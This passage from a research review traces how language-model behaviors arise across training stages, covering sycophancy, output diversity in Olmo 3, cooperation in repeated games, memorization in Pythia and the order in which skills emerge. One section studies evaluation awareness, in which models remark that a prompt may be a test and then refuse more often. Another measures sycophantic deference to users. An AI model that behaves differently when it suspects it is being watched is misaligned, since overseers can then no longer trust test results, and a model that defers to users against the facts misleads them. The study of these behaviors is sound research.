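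Few-shot prompts, which put solved examples before the question, show a base model what kind of answer to give, but they can also teach it the task. With sixteen labeled examples, the base version of Gemma 3 4B rose from −0.21 to +0.48 on the chat messages, while the post-trained version rose only from −0.72 to −0.27. In a test of sycophancy, examples of an assistant agreeing with users would introduce the behavior being tested.

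Even small changes in wording can alter the result. Only 8 of Laubrock's 18 comparisons showed a decline with all three versions of the authorship prompt.

The last thing to hold fixed is firmness. Yao and colleagues define a model's lead as the log probability of its own answer minus that of the answer the user suggests. The push is the amount by which the suggestion reduces that lead:

$$\text{push} = \text{lead}_{\text{before}} - \text{lead}_{\text{after}}$$

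The model switches to the suggested answer only if the user's push toward it is at least as large as the original answer's lead. A base model with a lead of 1 switches after a push of 1.5, while an assistant with a lead of 5 keeps its answer after a push of 3. The assistant switches less often even though the user moved it twice as far.

*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) compared 23 base models with their post-trained versions on questions that both could answer. Post-training reduced how often models switched answers under pressure from 23.3 to 16.3 percent, mainly because the post-trained versions favored the true answer more strongly to begin with. The study found no clear difference in how far pressure moved the two versions, relative to each model's own range of confidence. The benefit was also unreliable in small models. The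 post-trained version did worse than its base model in six pairs, five of them with 4 billion parameters or fewer.

### The dispute over sycophancy in base models

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) tested models from Anthropic. In each prompt, a user gives a short biography, states an opinion on politics, philosophy or language research, and asks the assistant to choose between two positions. Larger models sided with the user much more often than smaller ones. The amount of reinforcement learning made little difference, and the pattern appeared even without any. Perez and colleagues suggested that this may be because online discussions often take place between people who already agree.

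In *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic, at any size*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2023) found it hard to believe that base models are sycophantic, because a base model has no particular reason to predict that an unknown assistant will agree with the user. A well-calibrated one should therefore not strongly favor either answer, and OpenAI's base models didn't on the language-research questions. The original davinci agreed with the user 53.7 percent of the time and the newer davinci-002 53.5 percent, where 50 percent would mean the user's view had no influence. A commenter who ran the test on the unreleased GPT-4 base model got 56.7 percent. Two assistants, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were clearly sycophantic.

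Readers proposed several explanations for the conflict:

- **The prompt.** nostalgebraist had left out a phrase that Anthropic put at the start of the assistant's answer. With the phrase restored, davinci rose to 56.7 percent and davinci-002 fell to 52.6.
- **The measure.** Perez and colleagues counted the questions on which the agreeing answer was the more probable one, while nostalgebraist averaged its probability. A model that gives the agreeing answer 55 percent every time scores 100 on the first measure and 55 on the second. But nostalgebraist recalculated the results with the first measure and they hardly changed.
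- **The starting model.** Anthropic might have fine-tuned its "zero steps" model to act like a polite assistant before any reinforcement learning. Perez replied that it had not.

That leaves the pretraining data and other differences between the two companies' models, which outsiders can't inspect. Nostalgebraist also did not test code-davinci-002, the OpenAI base model behind text-davinci-002, so the assistant's sycophancy could have come from its fine-tuning or from that newer base.

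Later tests on open models partly support the findings of Perez and colleagues. Yang and colleagues ran three benchmarks on three model lineages. The first is the opinion test from 2022. The second, SycEval, measures how often a model drops a correct answer after the user argues against it. The third, ELEPHANT, scores advice for excessive validation and reluctance to challenge the user. The scores below are percentages for the base and final models, and higher scores mean more sycophancy.

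| Benchmark | SmolLM3 3B | Olmo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion test | 71.4 → 91.7 | 71.6 → 93.5 | 72.1 → 93.5 |
| SycEval | 65.9 → 42.6 | 78.4 → 67.9 | 59.0 → 45.7 |
| ELEPHANT | 41.2 → 74.5 | 52.9 → 86.8 | 47.5 → 74.0 |

All three base models agree with the user's opinion well over half the time, though less often than their post-trained versions do. On SycEval, however, post-training appears to reduce sycophancy in the same models. Some of the high base-model scores on SycEval may reflect unstable answers rather than sycophancy. In Huang and Cai's tests, Olmo 3 7B at the end of its first pretraining stage abandoned 46 percent of its verdicts after a neutral remark.

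Yao and colleagues argue that "sycophancy" covers two behaviors, deferring to a claim that appears in the prompt before the model answers and giving up an answer when the user objects. Every base model they tested showed the first behavior, and ranked the sources of a claim much as its post-trained assistant did, with a professor above an unreliable stranger. Part of this effect is priming, since a sentence that mentioned an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of the professor's statement. When told "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers, while assistants dropped more than half of their low-confidence ones.

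This distinction resolves several conflicts in the literature, but not the original one, because Perez and colleagues and nostalgebraist both tested opinions stated in the prompt. It also doesn't explain why Gupta and colleagues found that the OLMo 2 base model switched its answer on 5.3 percent of the questions it knew and its SFT version on 57.7 percent. In tests by Yao and colleagues and De Marez and colleagues, which include OLMo 2, base models generally switched more often than assistants when the claim was in the prompt. The difference may be partly because Gupta and colleagues pooled several kinds of cue, including invented earlier answers by the assistant.

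The evidence on objections is also mixed. Huang and Cai found that most of their lineages gave way to objections before post-training. They used moral judgments and wrote the first verdict themselves, whereas Yao and colleagues used factual questions and the model's own answers. Yao and colleagues also did not test Olmo 3, whose yielding rose sharply in midtraining. Running their factual questions on Olmo 3 checkpoints from just before and just after the start of midtraining would help show whether the type of question or the training data explains the disagreement.

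## Which post-training stage produces a behavior?

Comparing a base model with its finished assistant treats all the training between them as one step. In Olmo 3, that step contains at least three stages, and a developer who wants to remove a behavior needs to know which one to change. If the developer has released a checkpoint after each stage, a researcher can measure the behavior at each checkpoint and see where it changes. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) was an early study of this kind. It measured output diversity, the variety in a model's answers to the same prompt. According to Karouzos and colleagues, that study attributed the loss of diversity to the reward step, while later work attributed narrower stories to DPO and narrower solutions to reasoning problems to SFT. Stage comparisons can disagree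 even when every measurement is sound, because a change during a stage may not come from that stage's method.

### Adding up the stages

Let $B_0$ be the level of a behavior in the base model and $B_1, \dots, B_n$ its level after each post-training stage. The total change is then the sum of the stage differences:

$$B_n - B_0 = \sum_{s=1}^{n} (B_s - B_{s-1})$$

The changes in a behavior from stage to stage add up to the total change, as they would for any series of numbers, because the intermediate levels cancel. The difference between the scores before and after DPO, for example, measures how much the behavior changed during that stage. It doesn't measure how much DPO as a method changed the behavior, because each stage also brings new data and starts from the weights the earlier stages left. To isolate the method, a researcher would have to train again from the same checkpoint on the same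 data with a different method.

The starting point matters most when a behavior has a limit. Suppose that either of two stages, run alone, would cut diversity to 40 percent of the base level, and that neither can cut it further. Whichever stage runs first shows a difference of −60 points, and the other shows 0. Reversing the order swaps these differences, even though neither method has changed. Dropping the stage that shows −60 would not restore diversity, because the other stage would then make the whole cut.

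Reporting differences in points is also safer than reporting them as shares of the total change. If a behavior rises by 30 points in SFT, falls by 25 in DPO and rises by 5 in reinforcement learning, the net change is 10 points and SFT's share is 300 percent. A share measured at 7 billion parameters also may not hold for a larger model.

### Output diversity in Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt from 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B: the base model, three stages each of Think and Instruct, and six RL-Zero models. Their 15 tasks, most with 500 prompts, cover summarization, code, reasoning, instruction following, story writing and questions on which people's values differ. They deleted the reasoning traces before measuring, so the results concern only the final answers.

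Their main measure is semantic diversity. A separate network turns each answer into a vector $e_i$ that represents its meaning, and the score is the average distance between pairs of answers:

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j)$$

Here $K$ is 16, and a score of 0 means that the network detects no difference in meaning among the answers. The base model averaged 0.32, the final Think model 0.12 and the final Instruct model 0.11. A related measure, the Vendi score, converts the same similarities into an effective number of distinct answers, which fell from about 3.4 out of 16 to about 1.8. The other two measures count distinct word sequences and check whether answers contradict one another.

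The table gives the change in semantic diversity at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's level, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Branch | SFT | DPO | RL | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct are trained with the same three methods but lose diversity at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues link this difference to the SFT data. Two teacher models wrote Think's reasoning examples, while Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources. On this reading, imitating two similar teachers removed nearly all the diversity Think could lose, leaving little for DPO to remove. Instruct still had some diversity after SFT, so DPO had more effect on it.

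#### What changes along the true ancestry

The −38 for Instruct compares Instruct-SFT with the base model, but Instruct-SFT started from Think-SFT. Following the actual chain of checkpoints gives a different account:

| Checkpoint | Diversity, as % of base | Change from its parent |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 100 | |
| Think-SFT | 38 | −62 |
| Instruct-SFT | 62 | +24 |
| Instruct-DPO | 39 | −23 |
| Instruct (after RL) | 34 | −5 |

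The total is still −66. In the first version, SFT on broad data reduces Instruct's diversity by 38 points, and DPO reduces it by another 23. In the corrected version, Instruct first lost as much diversity as Think did, because the two were the same model at that point. Training on Instruct's data then restored 24 points, and DPO removed nearly the same amount.

The cancellation appears in individual tasks as well as in the average. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the changes were −66, +58 and −48 points. On CRUXEval, which asks for the output of a piece of code, they were −60, +51 and −63. On 14 of the 15 tasks, Instruct-DPO ended within 12 points of Think-SFT. The exception is GSM8K, a set of school math problems, where DPO raised Instruct's diversity by another 21 points.

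Karouzos and colleagues mention where Instruct-SFT started. They attribute the recovery to its varied data and add that it may also reflect what happens when a narrowed model is retrained. They also argue that both branches fall to a similar floor, and that the data can delay the fall but not raise the floor. The similar endpoints, 38 and 34 percent, are weaker evidence for a floor because the two branches did not descend separately from the base model. Instruct may simply have returned to a state it had already been in. Measuring the diversity of a base model trained directly on Instruct's SFT data would show how much diversity is lost when the broad data is used from the start. Ettinger and colleagues trained such a model to test which starting point gave better benchmark scores.

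Ancestry also matters when interpreting a result on gambling choices. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, asked 20 models to choose between pairs of risky options, such as a 70 percent chance of $100 and some alternative. Reasoning models came much closer than the others to always taking the option with the higher expected payoff. In the stage checkpoints of the open models, DPO and reinforcement learning had no systematic effect. Since Olmo 3's Think and Instruct share a base model, Ge and colleagues hypothesize that the initial SFT stage explains the difference between the two models. Ruling out the later stages is reasonable, but both models went through Think-SFT. If the hypothesis is right, Instruct's SFT data would have at least partly undone a consistency that Think's SFT data had produced.

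#### One method, three outcomes

Reinforcement learning (RL) on GSM8K is the clearest example of a method whose measured effect depends on its starting point. Think lost almost no diversity on these problems during RL, while Instruct lost 37 points. The RL-Zero models, which started from the base model, lost about 5 on average. Karouzos and colleagues explain the difference between Think and Instruct by their diversity before RL, when Think was already down to about a third of the base model's level and Instruct was still at 82 percent.

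That does not explain why the RL-Zero models, which had the most diversity to lose, lost so little. This may be partly because their training changed them less. Their accuracy on GSM8K was between 50 and 61 percent, against 56 for the base model and 93 for Think, so there is little reason to credit reinforcement learning with protecting their diversity. An RL-Zero model trained for longer on code is better evidence. Its training raised the share of programs that passed their tests on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, from 1.6 to 66.5 percent, while semantic diversity stayed close to the base model's (0.44 against 0.41).

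Even there, the correct programs were less varied than the base model's correct ones. A base model's answers differ partly because they are wrong in different ways, so any stage that improves accuracy will tend to lower the diversity score. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on six tasks using only correct answers. They estimate that about 83 percent of the narrowing remained on an instruction-following test, 57 to 64 percent on mathematics, and less than 10 percent on HumanEval. Most of the variety that SFT removed on HumanEval was therefore among failed programs and not worth keeping.

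Whether SFT appears to raise or lower diversity also depends on the measure. In story writing, Think's semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20 after SFT, while the variety of its word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80.

#### Is the loss in the weights or in the reasoning format?

Reasoning before each answer could make the Think models' answers less diverse, even if the training data did not. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues started each response with an empty reasoning block, so the models had to answer immediately. They report that diversity did not recover and conclude that the loss is in the models' weights.

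For the final Think model, that holds on 12 of the 15 tasks, where the score moved by less than 0.06 in either direction. The three summarization tasks are different:

| Summaries of | Base | Think | Think without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| BBC articles (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |

On Reddit posts, diversity returned almost to the base level. The summaries also got much worse: without reasoning, a judge model preferred Think's summaries to the reference summaries 13, 50 and 74 percent of the time on the three tasks, down from 38, 98 and 96 percent. Much of the extra variety may therefore have come from bad summaries. The developers had also trained these models to reason first, so an empty reasoning block is unfamiliar to them. The test makes the reasoning format an unlikely explanation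 for most of the lost diversity, but "no recovery" is too strong for summarization.

Karouzos and colleagues are mostly careful about claiming causation. They say that the location of the loss "co-varies" with the data and leave experiments that change the data to future work, although they also write in the abstract that data composition determines the collapse. Their study is good evidence against the claim that any one method always accounts for most of the loss. But Think's and Instruct's SFT stages differ in their teachers, their prompts, the presence of reasoning traces and the model they started from, so the study can't show that the number of teachers explains the difference. Adding more teachers to Think's data might not reduce the loss.

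### Evaluation awareness in Olmo 3 32B

Output diversity mostly falls during post-training. Verbalized evaluation awareness, in which a model writes in its reasoning that it may be taking a test, goes up and down. This matters because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. An earlier study by the interpretability company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found such remarks in roughly 3 to 6 percent of responses, and models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those responses.

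The same study found nearly twice as many remarks in Olmo 3.1 32B Think as in Olmo 3 32B Think. The two models share a base model, SFT data, DPO data and RL data, but the newer one had about three more weeks of RLVR. Comparing them is much closer to an ablation than comparing successive stages is, because the extra training added no new method or dataset. However, there was only one run of each length, so it is unknown how much the rate would vary between repeated runs.

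Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, followed the behavior through the rest of the pipeline. They used 444 prompts from five safety benchmarks, all harmful requests, jailbreak attempts or attempts to misuse an AI agent. Each checkpoint answered every prompt eight times, and a language model judged whether the reasoning in each response considered that the prompt might be a test.

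- **Pretraining:** About 1.2 percent of reasoning traces contained such a remark at the last of five pretraining checkpoints. Over the same period, the share of responses with a properly closed reasoning section grew from 0 to 68 percent, so the low rate isn't just a failure to produce reasoning.
- **SFT:** The rate was already high at the earliest SFT checkpoint measured, and it drifted down slightly as SFT continued.
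- **DPO:** The one released checkpoint had a much lower rate.
- **RLVR:** Across ten checkpoints of Olmo 3.1, the rate rose about 1.5 times on average. On Fortress, the benchmark with the most realistic prompts, it rose 2 to 2.5 times from a lower starting level.

A reader of the post noticed that the pretraining curve ends near 1 percent, but the finished base model, from which SFT starts, shows about 15 percent. Midtraining and the long-document stage lie between those two checkpoints. The reader measured the missing checkpoints and traced most of the jump to the long-document stage. Anyone who compared only the last pretraining checkpoint with the first SFT checkpoint would have wrongly attributed the rise to SFT.

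The part of the rise that comes from SFT seems to happen early in that stage, but the released checkpoints are too far apart to show how early. A public set of checkpoints, *OLMo-3-32B SFT* from cbai-eval-awareness, covers the first 100 steps of Think's SFT at 25-step intervals. It comes from a rerun of those steps with the original data in the original order.

#### Why did DPO lower the rate?

Bharadwaj and Kirk looked for the cause in the training data. They ran the same judge on the responses to 6,735 safety prompts that occur in both the SFT and the DPO data. The judge found remarks about testing in 21 percent of the SFT responses, which DeepSeek-R1 had written. In the DPO data, it found them in 8 percent of the preferred responses, from Qwen3 32B, and in 1.6 percent of the rejected ones, from Qwen3 0.6B.

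The 21 percent figure suggests a simple explanation for the SFT result, since a model trained to imitate text that often mentions tests should learn to mention them. The DPO result is harder to interpret, because the rate fell even though the preferred responses contain more such remarks than the rejected ones. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that training on the preferred responses pulled the model down toward their rate of 8 percent, which is still well below 21 percent.

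A reader objected that DPO does not work that way, because it trains on the contrast within each pair and not on the preferred responses alone. The reader used a deliberately crude model to make the point. Suppose that responses differ only in whether they mention a test, and that the remark occurs independently in a share $a$ of preferred responses and a share $b$ of rejected ones. A pair then teaches the model something only if exactly one of its two responses contains the remark. The remark is in the preferred response alone with probability $a(1-b)$, and in the rejected response alone with probability $b(1-a)$. If the model makes the remark at rate $q$ before DPO, the loss is lowest at a new rate $p$ for which

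$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{q}{1-q}\left(\frac{a(1-b)}{b(1-a)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is a setting that controls how closely DPO holds the model to its starting probabilities. The fraction in the large brackets is greater than 1 whenever $a$ is greater than $b$, so the rate should rise. With 8 and 1.6 percent, the fraction is about 5.3. If $\beta$ were 1, a model that started at 21 percent would end at 59 percent. The rate in the SFT data doesn't appear in the formula at all.

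The objection seems right about the proposed mechanism, but it doesn't explain the fall. Real responses differ in thousands of ways, and DPO rewards or penalizes each one as a whole. The preferred responses may share some other feature, such as a more direct style of reasoning that includes less speculation about tests. The effect could also vary between prompts. DPO can even shift probability to text that resembles neither response, as Karouzos and colleagues mention in their review of the method, and the one-feature model cannot represent this. Also, the datasets that Bharadwaj and Kirk name are those for the 7B model, while the checkpoints they measured are 32B.

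A direct test would remove the pairs in which only one response mentions a test, then repeat DPO from the same SFT checkpoint. If the rate fell just as far, the cause would have to be something else in the responses or in the method. The fall may be part of a broader change, because Sun, Conmy and Engels found in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* that safety-related values in Olmo 3 7B Instruct also rose during SFT and fell during DPO.

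Researchers cannot use the data to trace the behavior to RLVR, because the rollouts are not public. In the longer run of Olmo 3.1, remarks about testing became more common with more RLVR, but this doesn't show whether the remarks helped the model earn rewards or increased along with other changes in its reasoning.

Bharadwaj and Kirk also checked whether the model refused more often when it mentioned being tested. They compared responses to the same Fortress question, because the prompts that elicit such remarks are often ones the model would refuse anyway. The gap in refusals between responses with and without the remarks seemed to widen during RLVR, but it varied a great deal between checkpoints. SFT, which raised the rate of remarks early in post-training, had no clear effect on the gap.

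### The same comparison across seven lineages

All of this evidence comes from one model family, Olmo 3, so a difference between stages could be typical of SFT or DPO, or it could come from the Allen Institute's datasets. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du et al., 2026) compares a base model, an SFT checkpoint and a later checkpoint in each of seven lineages: Olmo 3, Tülu 3, SmolLM2, Zephyr, InternLM2, DeepSeekMath and Nemotron-Cascade. The later checkpoint came from DPO in four lineages and from reinforcement learning in three.

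They studied cooperation in repeated games. In one of these, each player either keeps a unit of money or puts it into a pool, which the game multiplies and divides equally among everyone, contributors or not. The group does best if all contribute, but each player does better by holding back. Copies of one checkpoint played 200 rounds against each other in seven such games, and saw either the last 2 rounds or the last 40. Models often cooperate less when they can see more of the past, which the researchers call the memory curse. If $p_s(L)$ is the cooperation rate at stage $s$ with $L$ visible rounds, the effect of the longer history is

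$$H_s = p_s(40) - p_s(2)$$

and the stage difference for SFT is $H_{\text{SFT}} - H_{\text{base}}$. The results below are averages over the six games with a simple choice between cooperating and not, in percentage points.

| | Mean | Standard deviation across lineages | Lineages below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| History effect, base | −1.17 | 3.92 | 2 of 7 |
| History effect, SFT | −8.11 | 5.46 | 7 of 7 |
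| History effect, later checkpoint | −10.93 | 6.40 | 7 of 7 |
| Stage difference, base to SFT | −6.93 | 7.30 | 6 of 7 |
| Stage difference, SFT to later checkpoint | −2.82 | 4.37 | 6 of 7 |

Six of seven lineages reacted more strongly to a long history after SFT than before it, although their SFT datasets differ. This agreement makes it less likely that one developer's data explain the result. The spread among lineages indicates how much the effect depends on the recipe, and it is larger than the average effect. A 95 percent interval for the average SFT difference runs from about −13.7 to −0.2 points, just excluding zero, while the interval for the later stage includes zero. For a single new lineage, the 95 percent prediction interval for the SFT difference is much wider, from about −26 to +12 points. A forecaster could reasonably expect the next model's SFT stage to make the memory curse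 worse, but should have little confidence in the size of the change.

The seven lineages are also not fully independent, since Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 both come from the Allen Institute, and SmolLM2 and Zephyr both come from Hugging Face. More importantly, SFT comes first in all seven, so its larger effect could be due to how it trains the model or to its being the first stage to turn a text predictor into an assistant. Lineages with a different order of stages, or with reinforcement learning straight from the base model, would help separate those explanations.

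Comparing stages also requires checking which checkpoint each model was trained from. For Olmo 3, Liu and colleagues used Instruct-SFT, so the "SFT" difference covers two rounds of SFT. For InternLM2, they checked the documentation and chose the base model from which SFT started, rather than a separately released one with additional pretraining. SmolLM2's SFT model is listed as having a parent with a longer context than the base model in the panel, so the difference between the base and SFT models may include a little extra training.

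The base models are another source of uncertainty. In a game where donating costs the player something and benefits the others, they cooperated about 54 percent of the time regardless of the payoffs. SFT models cooperated about 14 percent of the time, and later checkpoints about 10 percent. The base models' rate may reflect near-random choice more than generosity. If so, part of SFT's effect was to teach the models to play the game at all. But random choice can't fully explain the base models' behavior, because they cooperated well over half the time in other games, and two of them, InternLM2 and the Qwen3 model behind Nemotron-Cascade, already cooperated 6 to 8 points less when they saw a longer history.

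The apparent effect of a stage also depends on the test. In single decisions with no history, the later checkpoints contributed to the shared pool 8.6 points more often than the SFT checkpoints did. In repeated play with 40 visible rounds, they contributed 0.8 points less often. This is partly because swapping a checkpoint in repeated play also swaps its partners, so small differences can compound over 200 rounds. Liu and colleagues therefore also gave SFT and later checkpoints identical records of past rounds. When the models were told the game would probably continue, seeing the records lowered contributions by 16 points in the SFT models and 22 in the later ones. When they were told the round was the last, the drop was larger in the SFT models, at 16 points compared with 12. These averages vary widely between lineages, so the reversal is uncertain.

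Comparing only three checkpoints per lineage can also miss later changes. Liu and colleagues followed Nemotron-Cascade through seven training stages. All six checkpoints after the base model showed a stronger memory curse than the base. But a round of reinforcement learning on instruction following, which came after the checkpoint in the main panel, raised cooperation again with both short and long histories, so post-training had not lowered cooperation permanently.

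## What do pretraining checkpoints and repeated runs show?

Each new post-training stage usually changes both the method and the data. Pretraining is simpler because the loss function stays the same for hundreds of billions of tokens, and the mix of text often does too. A researcher can test dozens of checkpoints from this stage and plot how a behavior develops.

Testing checkpoints from throughout pretraining shows when a behavior appeared, whether it developed as the loss fell and, if the data order is public, which text the model had trained on by then. A test of the finished model shows only that the behavior is there. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) found that small Pythia models began to learn gender agreement, a point of grammar, between steps 100 and 1,000. Over about the same steps, the models abruptly came to prefer male words to female ones in simple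 test sentences. Both changes happened within the first 2.1 billion of 300 billion training tokens, so a search for their cause in the data can be limited to less than 1 percent of the text.

Behavior doesn't always improve as the loss falls. In four of the five model sizes that van der Wal and colleagues studied, accuracy on some standard tests dropped between steps 10,000 and 100,000. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) reports that the loss kept falling almost without interruption. The loss is an average over all tokens, so it can improve while a particular ability gets worse.

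### Memorization and word frequency in Pythia

Biderman and colleagues used Pythia's known data order to test whether models are more likely to memorize text from late in training. They expected this because the model has had less time to absorb that text into its general knowledge. They gave the 12B model the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and counted the sequence as memorized if the model reproduced the next 32 exactly.

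Instead, the number of memorized sequences per batch closely fit a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that occur at a constant rate:

$$P(k) = \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

Here $k$ is the number of memorized sequences in a batch and $\lambda$ is the average number per batch. If $\lambda$ were 5, about 18 percent of batches at any point in the run would contain exactly five memorized sequences, and 0.7 percent would contain none. Biderman and colleagues concluded that developers can't prevent memorization by moving sensitive text to the start or end of training. They still recommended putting it first, so that developers can notice a problem before the run is over.

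A good Poisson fit doesn't rule out a small trend in the rate. If $\lambda$ averaged 5 and fell steadily over the run from 10 percent above that average to 10 percent below, the variance of the counts would be less than 2 percent higher than with a constant rate, which would be hard to see in a plot of the fit.

In their other checkpoint study, Biderman and colleagues examined when accuracy starts to depend on how often a model has seen the relevant terms. For each checkpoint, they counted how often the numbers in arithmetic problems, or the names in trivia questions, had appeared in the training text so far. After step 65,000, 45 percent of the way through training, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on the more frequent terms. This correlation was absent at earlier checkpoints and mostly absent in smaller models throughout training. In multiplication, the accuracy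 gap between the most and least frequent numbers kept widening as training went on.

The smaller models may have lacked the correlation because they got too few answers right for one to appear. Those with under a billion parameters did poorly even late in training and with up to 16 solved examples in the prompt. The correlation in larger models doesn't show that word frequency caused the higher accuracy, since a number like 10 is both common and easy to multiply. It is also unclear what was special about step 65,000, because Pythia has no runs with a different data order at 2.8 billion parameters or more.

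### Estimating memorization from a single run

A model can reproduce a passage without having memorized it. For example, any capable model can continue a list of consecutive numbers. A better measure of memorization is how much training on the passage improved the model's predictions of it. Calculating this directly would require a second training run without the passage. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) estimates it from one run using difference-in-differences, a method from economics that compares how treated and untreated groups change over the same period.

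Let $\bar{Y}_c(g)$ be the average log-likelihood, at checkpoint $c$, of the sequences that the model trains on at step $g$. Let $\bar{Y}_c(\infty)$ be the same average for held-out sequences, which the model never trains on. The estimated effect of training on the batch is

$$\hat{\tau}_{g,c} = \big(\bar{Y}_c(g) - \bar{Y}_{g-1}(g)\big) - \big(\bar{Y}_c(\infty) - \bar{Y}_{g-1}(\infty)\big)$$

where $g-1$ is the last checkpoint before the model sees the batch. In this invented example, higher numbers mean better predictions:

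| | Before training on the batch | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences in the batch | −5,100 | −5,040 | +60 |
| Held-out sequences | −5,000 | −4,980 | +20 |

The model improved by 20 points on text it had never seen, so about 20 points of its 60-point gain on the batch reflect general progress, and the other 40 are the estimated memorization. Comparing only the scores after training would give −60, wrongly suggesting that training on the batch had hurt, because these sequences happened to be harder to begin with.

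The estimate assumes that, without training on the batch, the model would have improved by the same amount on both groups, and that the batch has no effect before the model trains on it. The method is usable on Pythia because the data order is known, so researchers can tell which sequences fall between any two checkpoints and which checkpoints come before and after a given batch. The assumptions are plausible because EleutherAI shuffled the data randomly. If it had put all the computer code last, for instance, the model might have been improving faster on ordinary held-out text than on the late batches.

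A model that had already seen near-copies of a passage would predict it better even before training on the passage itself. Lesci and colleagues therefore used the models trained on the deduplicated Pile and limited the main analysis to their first pass through it. They scored 100 sequences from each 1,000-step interval, along with 2,000 held-out ones.

Larger models memorized more text and retained it longer, while the 70M model retained nothing measurable. Memorization measured immediately after training on a batch was strongest earlier in the run, when the learning rate was high. By the end of the first pass through the data, the models had forgotten much of the earlier text and remembered the last batches best. Lesci and colleagues suggest that large updates store new text strongly but also overwrite old text, while the small updates late in training do less of both. If so, the learning-rate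 schedule, which is part of the recipe, influences what a model remembers. But they studied only one schedule, in which the rate falls during training, so they can't fully separate the effect of the learning rate from the effect of the amount of training.

These results conflict with Biderman and colleagues' finding that training order hardly matters. Lesci and colleagues attribute the conflict to the studies' different measures and statistics. A count of exact reproductions also includes passages that a model could have completed without seeing them. In a shuffled corpus, such passages would be spread evenly through training and could hide a trend in the rest.

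### Do different models learn skills in the same order?

If models from several developers acquire skills in the same order, no single developer's data can explain that order. The April 2026 study *What do Language Models Learn and When?* tested whether the order is shared across OLMo 2, Olmo 3, LLM360 and Pythia models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. It used 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 composite ones, such as doing that and then capitalizing the result. A skill counts as emerging at the first checkpoint where accuracy passes a threshold, which is 80 percent in the main comparison.

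The researchers ranked the tasks by when they emerged and compared the rankings for 45 pairs of models. The rank correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. Copying came first, followed by simple changes to words, then translation, and finally a long tail of harder tasks. The rankings for Amber and Crystal, the two LLM360 models with very different training data, had a correlation of 0.87.

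Model size seems to matter at least as much as the training data. OLMo 2 1B agreed more closely with Pythia 1.4B (0.92) than with OLMo 2 13B (0.72).

The result also depends on how the study defines emergence. When an alternative analysis counted a skill as emerged once a model reached a set fraction of its own best score, the average correlation fell to about 0.5. The researchers prefer the fixed threshold because a weak model can reach half of a poor best score without being able to do the task. That is reasonable, but the fixed threshold ties all the skills a model never masters for last place, so the correlation between two models can come partly from both failing at the same hard tasks.

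The study also proposes that models learn composite skills after their parts. This held in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases the composite emerged before one of its parts, and in three it emerged before both. The figure of 54 may overstate the pattern, because a composite skill that a model never masters cannot count against it.

The agreement between these models is good evidence that the order in which they learn tasks doesn't depend on one developer's corpus. It is weaker evidence that the order comes from the training objective, because all the models predict the next token and most of their data is similar web text, code and books. Some tasks are also harder than others, which could produce the same order under a different objective. For example, a model trained to fill in hidden words might well learn to copy a string before it learns to translate French, because copying requires no knowledge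 of French.

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) also varied the architecture. They trained 18 small models, with six seeds each of a transformer (the usual design) and two recurrent designs, Mamba and RWKV. All 18 were trained on the same text at each step. From step 80 onward, the models' word probabilities correlated at 0.93 or more across seeds and architectures.

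All the models went through the same phases, as did Pythia and a set of GPT-2 models trained on other data. Their predictions first resembled the frequencies of single words, then of word pairs, then of longer sequences. One would expect this from the next-token loss, since frequent words and sequences are likely to occur again. But Michaelov and colleagues didn't vary the objective, and the frequencies come from the training text, so the sequence of phases could depend on both the objective and the text.

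### How much do two runs differ by chance?

PolyPythias lets researchers estimate how much two pretraining runs differ by chance. It has ten runs at each of five sizes: 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M parameters. Each new run uses the original recipe with a different seed, which changes both the initial weights and the order of the training text.

Van der Wal and colleagues found that average results were mostly stable across seeds. Accuracy was similar, and most measures began to change around step 1,000 at every model size. The amount of grammatical and semantic information in the models' activations leveled off around step 10,000. Each run used a different data order, so a particular stretch of text is unlikely to explain this timing.

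Individual answers were much less stable. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the multiple-choice answers of each run with those of the original run, using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two runs agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. By the end of training, kappa was about 0.5.

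Suppose two runs each answer 60 of 100 four-option questions correctly, but only 48 of those questions are the same. Each run then gets 12 questions right that the other gets wrong, and both get 28 wrong. If they choose the same wrong option on 14 of those 28, they agree on 62 questions and disagree on 38, even though their scores are identical. About 25 agreements would be expected by chance, so kappa is about 0.49.

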